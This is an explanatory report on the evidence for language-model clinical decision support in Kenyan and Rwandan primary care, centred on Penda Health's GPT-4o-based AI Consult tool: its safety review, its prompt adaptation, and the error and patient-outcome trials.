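*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers, who study for three years and then complete a one-year internship, provide much of the primary care. A system that advises them could be useful without matching a specialist, as at the hospital in Ulaanbaatar. But it has to suit clinics that can run few tests, and most of the text that language models learn from describes medicine in richer countries.

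Most of the evidence on how language-model decision support works in African clinics comes from AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, which together see more than 1,000 patients a day. Researchers have also tested language models on written questions from African health workers, and those results look much better than anything measured in a clinic.

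### Questions from nurses and community health workers

AfriMed-QA was the first large set of African multiple-choice medical questions in English. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) note that models performed differently on it than on questions from American exams. They think differences in diseases and health services probably explain part of this. Because multiple-choice questions supply the possible answers, they can't show whether a model would have suggested an unavailable scan on its own.

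Rutunda and colleagues built a more realistic test in Rwanda. They asked 101 community health workers, who have only narrow medical training, to record questions about typical patients in Kinyarwanda, the national language. Rwandan general practitioners and nurses answered the questions, and so did five language models. Experts then scored a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including safety, completeness and understanding of local conditions.

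In English, Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53. Gemini-2 scored 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners on average. Four of the five models scored only 0.15 points lower on average in Kinyarwanda than in English, and still scored higher than the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron-70B, gave unusable answers in Kinyarwanda and had the lowest average in English, although it was the only model specialised for medicine.

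A Kenyan test had similar results. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used 507 cases from a collection written by 145 nurses in three counties. Five models and 51 Kenyan medical graduates advised the nurse in each case. Six Kenyan family doctors scored the answers without knowing their source.

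| Average score out of 5 | Graduates | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Omits nothing critical | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Would do little harm if wrong | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Includes nothing irrelevant | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

The graduates did better on local culture and resources, scoring 4.33, but OpenAI's o3 scored 4.86. This is surprising for a foreign model, though the prompt told each model to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines where appropriate.

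Both tests probably exaggerate the models' advantage. More than half of the Kenyan graduates had less than a year's experience, and they wrote their answers by hand. The Rwandan clinicians also wrote briefly, and Rutunda and his co-authors noticed that the evaluators seemed to prefer the models' longer, more structured answers, though a nurse with patients waiting might not.

The questions were also cleaner than real ones, because nurses in Rwanda rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings for reasons such as missing information or poor sound. A high average score for following guidelines also doesn't show that a model applies Kenyan rules where they conflict with American ones. The neuroradiology vignettes tested only such conflicts, and the models did badly on them even when the prompt named the local guideline.

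### Advice at the press of a button

Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024, as a button in its electronic medical record. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* reports that clinicians who pressed the button chose one of four prompts. The most detailed prompt returned several paragraphs about possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. Penda had not added Kenyan guidelines to the prompt or trained the model on Kenyan patients.

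Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had used this prompt (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, 2026). They judged that the advice fully or mostly followed local guidelines in 1,455 visits (99%), but found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), including 37 that raised major safety concerns. Only 14 responses failed the guideline check, so at least 101 of the 115 potentially harmful ones passed it. The most common problems were unsuitable drugs and the omission of a critical possible diagnosis.

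Advice that didn't suit local conditions is harder to count. The reviewers found only seven responses (0.5%) that failed to fit the patient's culture, finances or available resources. They judged the diagnostic reasoning separately and found that it fitted the patient's circumstances only partly in 78 cases (5.3%) and not at all in another seven. According to the paper's discussion, however, inappropriate advice was often poorly tailored to Kenya, for example because a test was unavailable or a drug was not on the local list. The reviewers put only three of the 115 harmful responses in the category for cultural or contextual problems, but they may have classed a drug the clinics didn't stock as an unsuitable drug instead.

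Fifty responses (3.4%) contained invented or inaccurate content, some of it with an obviously local cause. The model read "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician had meant "fair general condition". It also flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although this is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. Altitude complicated the anaemia predictions in a similar way.

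In 917 of the visits (62%), clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. The researchers were most concerned about which advice clinicians followed. Harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final notes in 67 of 115 cases (58%). Of the 547 visits in which the clinician's initial notes raised a safety concern, the model's advice reduced the risk in only 118 (22%).

This looks like automation bias, but clinicians who left their plans unchanged could produce much of the same pattern. The researchers audited the cases with major concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changed nothing would seem to have followed harmful advice when the model endorsed a mistake, and would have ignored helpful advice when it pointed one out. Many of the major concerns were also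 matters of judgement, and one reviewer accounted for ten of the 37.

Penda's quality team checked the follow-up records and safety reports of patients whose clinicians had received harmful advice, and found no resulting harm. Penda was not neutral, since it recruited the reviewers and employed two of the four people who set the reference answers used to calibrate those reviewers.

Even rare mistakes about local conditions can do harm if they make clinicians ignore good advice. Agweyu and colleagues cite research in which Penda's clinicians said that poorly adapted responses had reduced their confidence in the tool.

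### Fitting the tool to Kenyan clinics

Clinicians no longer had to press a button to run the second version, from January 2025. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that it runs whenever a clinician fills in and leaves one of five important fields in the record: the patient's main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the drugs. The software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

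A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, and the clinician can open or ignore it. Red means a serious safety concern and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still leave the decision unchanged. In one case, a red warning prompted a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

Penda adapted the tool by changing its prompt, without retraining the model. The new prompt included a summary of relevant guidelines, details of how Penda's clinics work, and examples of problems for each warning colour. Choosing these examples is much like setting a threshold for tuberculosis software, but in words. In Penda's examples, missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, were red. In early tests the model also gave red warnings for many gaps in the patient's history. The warnings were reasonable, but acting on them would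 have required too big a change in how clinicians took notes, so Penda made the rule more lenient. It also stopped the model from recommending tests that its clinics didn't have.

Getting the timing right took as much work as the medical content. Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and would find it awkward to take back. Once the tool was in use, so many requests reached the model at the same time that warnings arrived too late. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Penda also chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because even good advice would be useless if it arrived after the clinician had made a decision.

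### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and his co-authors studied the new version from 30 January to 18 April 2025 in 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic, which left 57 with it and 49 without. The tool ran silently for the other 49, so the researchers knew which warnings those clinicians would have received. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

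To count errors, 108 doctors read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study existed. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover the period from 1 March. The error rates in the table are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

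| Visits with an error in | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

The reductions are worthwhile, but the reviewers still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool. Even among visits that ended with a green tick for the diagnosis, they found a diagnostic error in 20.5%, compared with 46.2% of those that ended in red.

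These judgements are uncertain. Two doctors who read the same notes agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than chance (kappa 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Only 29 of the 108 doctors were from Kenya, although the researchers told all of them what resources the clinics had.

The doctors also judged the visits only from the written notes. If a clinician asks about allergies but doesn't write down the answer, the history looks incomplete. A red warning that makes the clinician record the answer improves the score without changing the patient's care. This may partly explain why history errors fell the most. Better record-keeping can't easily explain a better choice of drug, but a fuller note could make the same choice look better justified.

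The software had much less effect without support from managers. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3% and diagnostic errors by 6.4%, and neither change was statistically significant. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red problem. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians who ignored it and told each of them how they compared with others. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red problem fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Engineers also improved the tool during the first month, so coaching may not fully explain the later results.

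Some clinicians seem to have learned from the warnings. Among those with the tool, the share of visits in which at least one field was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%. They may have become better clinicians, or better at writing notes that avoid warnings.

Patients reported little difference. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinician did not. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 39% of patients. The safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that two patients died who might have lived if clinicians had followed the tool's warnings. In one case, a clinician had ignored several red warnings.

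OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the reviewing doctors. Many of the paper's authors worked for either OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded review limit how much these ties could have influenced the error counts, but the study needed to be repeated independently.

### A randomised trial with patient outcomes

That came in June 2026, with the trial by Agweyu and colleagues. The Gates Foundation funded it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, and the non-profit PATH sponsored it. Three of its authors worked for Penda. Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its remit, so the trial did not need the regulator's permission.

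The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned trip to a hospital, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Staff phoned the patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing whose clinicians had AI Consult, and lost touch with fewer than 1%.

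Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the result because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, treated 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the group without it. If treatment fails more often there for other reasons, the raw figures make the tool look worse than it is. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure applies only to the adjusted odds.

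The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. A common rule of thumb for the number of patients needed, with the trial's allowance of 1.5 for similarities between patients of the same clinician, is:

patients per group ≈ 1.5 × 16 × average rate × (1 − average rate) ÷ difference²

Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even a large reduction in errors may prevent few treatment failures. The trial's estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which takes about 7,100 patients in total, and aimed for 9,000, partly to allow for dropouts. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.75% would take about 141,000. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the trial's authors, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take 139,000.

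Earlier use of the tool may also have narrowed the gap between the groups. The trial began in the same clinics four days after the earlier study ended. If the new random assignment ignored the old one, about half of the clinicians without the tool had just spent 11 weeks using it, and they could have kept some of the habits they learned from it.

The notes improved again. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool. These seem to be the same six doctors who scored the Kenyan vignettes, so a preference for fuller writing could have influenced both results.

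More specific measures showed less improvement. The trial detected no difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, diagnosed high blood pressure or referred malnourished children to a nutritionist. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

The six doctors also examined 1,000 red warnings. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians fully followed 195, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The doctors thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284 cases. As in Pinggu, some clinicians may have had reasons they didn't record in the notes, but the doctors evidently expected them to act on more of the warnings.

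Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told WEMU that the tool helped her find a heart defect in a four-month-old boy. He had a fever and a stuffy nose, and she thought he had a cold until a yellow warning drew her attention to his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed the defect. She said she would otherwise have sent him home. A trial of 10,000 people might not detect benefits or harms this rare, even if they matter greatly to a few children.

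### How much of the benefit came from localisation

Nobody has measured the effect of the Kenyan adjustments separately. Penda added guidelines to the prompt at the same time as it changed when the tool runs, how it displays warnings and how clinicians learn to use it. The first version's rate of harmful responses (7.8%) also can't be compared with the second version's rate of unsuitable red warnings (4.2%). The first version produced several paragraphs about every case, while a red warning covers a single serious problem, and different doctors reviewed the two versions using different scales.

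The evidence suggests the changes to workflow mattered more than the guideline text. Reviewers thought the first version's advice already followed Kenyan guidelines nearly all the time, so adherence had little room to improve. But clinicians used it in only 47% of visits during the three-month safety study, and usually changed nothing when they did. The second version checked every visit, and most of its effect on treatment errors appeared only after the coaching began.

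A guideline can also change practice without a language model. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added simple decision trees for some common conditions to its medical record. Within a year, alongside other efforts to improve quality, adherence to national guidelines at its clinics rose from about 40% to over 90%, according to Korom and colleagues. The trees covered few conditions, and Penda wanted the language model for the rest. For the conditions the trees did cover, most of the improvement came before AI Consult existed.

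Penda could easily test whether the Kenyan guideline text improves the model's advice, because its software can run without showing clinicians the output. It could send the same notes to the model twice, with and without the text in the prompt, and have local doctors compare the warnings. This would not show whether clinicians would follow the localised advice more often.

The results may also differ outside Penda's network. Its urban clinics have laboratories, pharmacies, regular audits and a good electronic record. Clinicians in a rural public clinic may make more mistakes for the tool to catch, but they may lack the internet connection to receive a warning in three seconds or the recommended drug.
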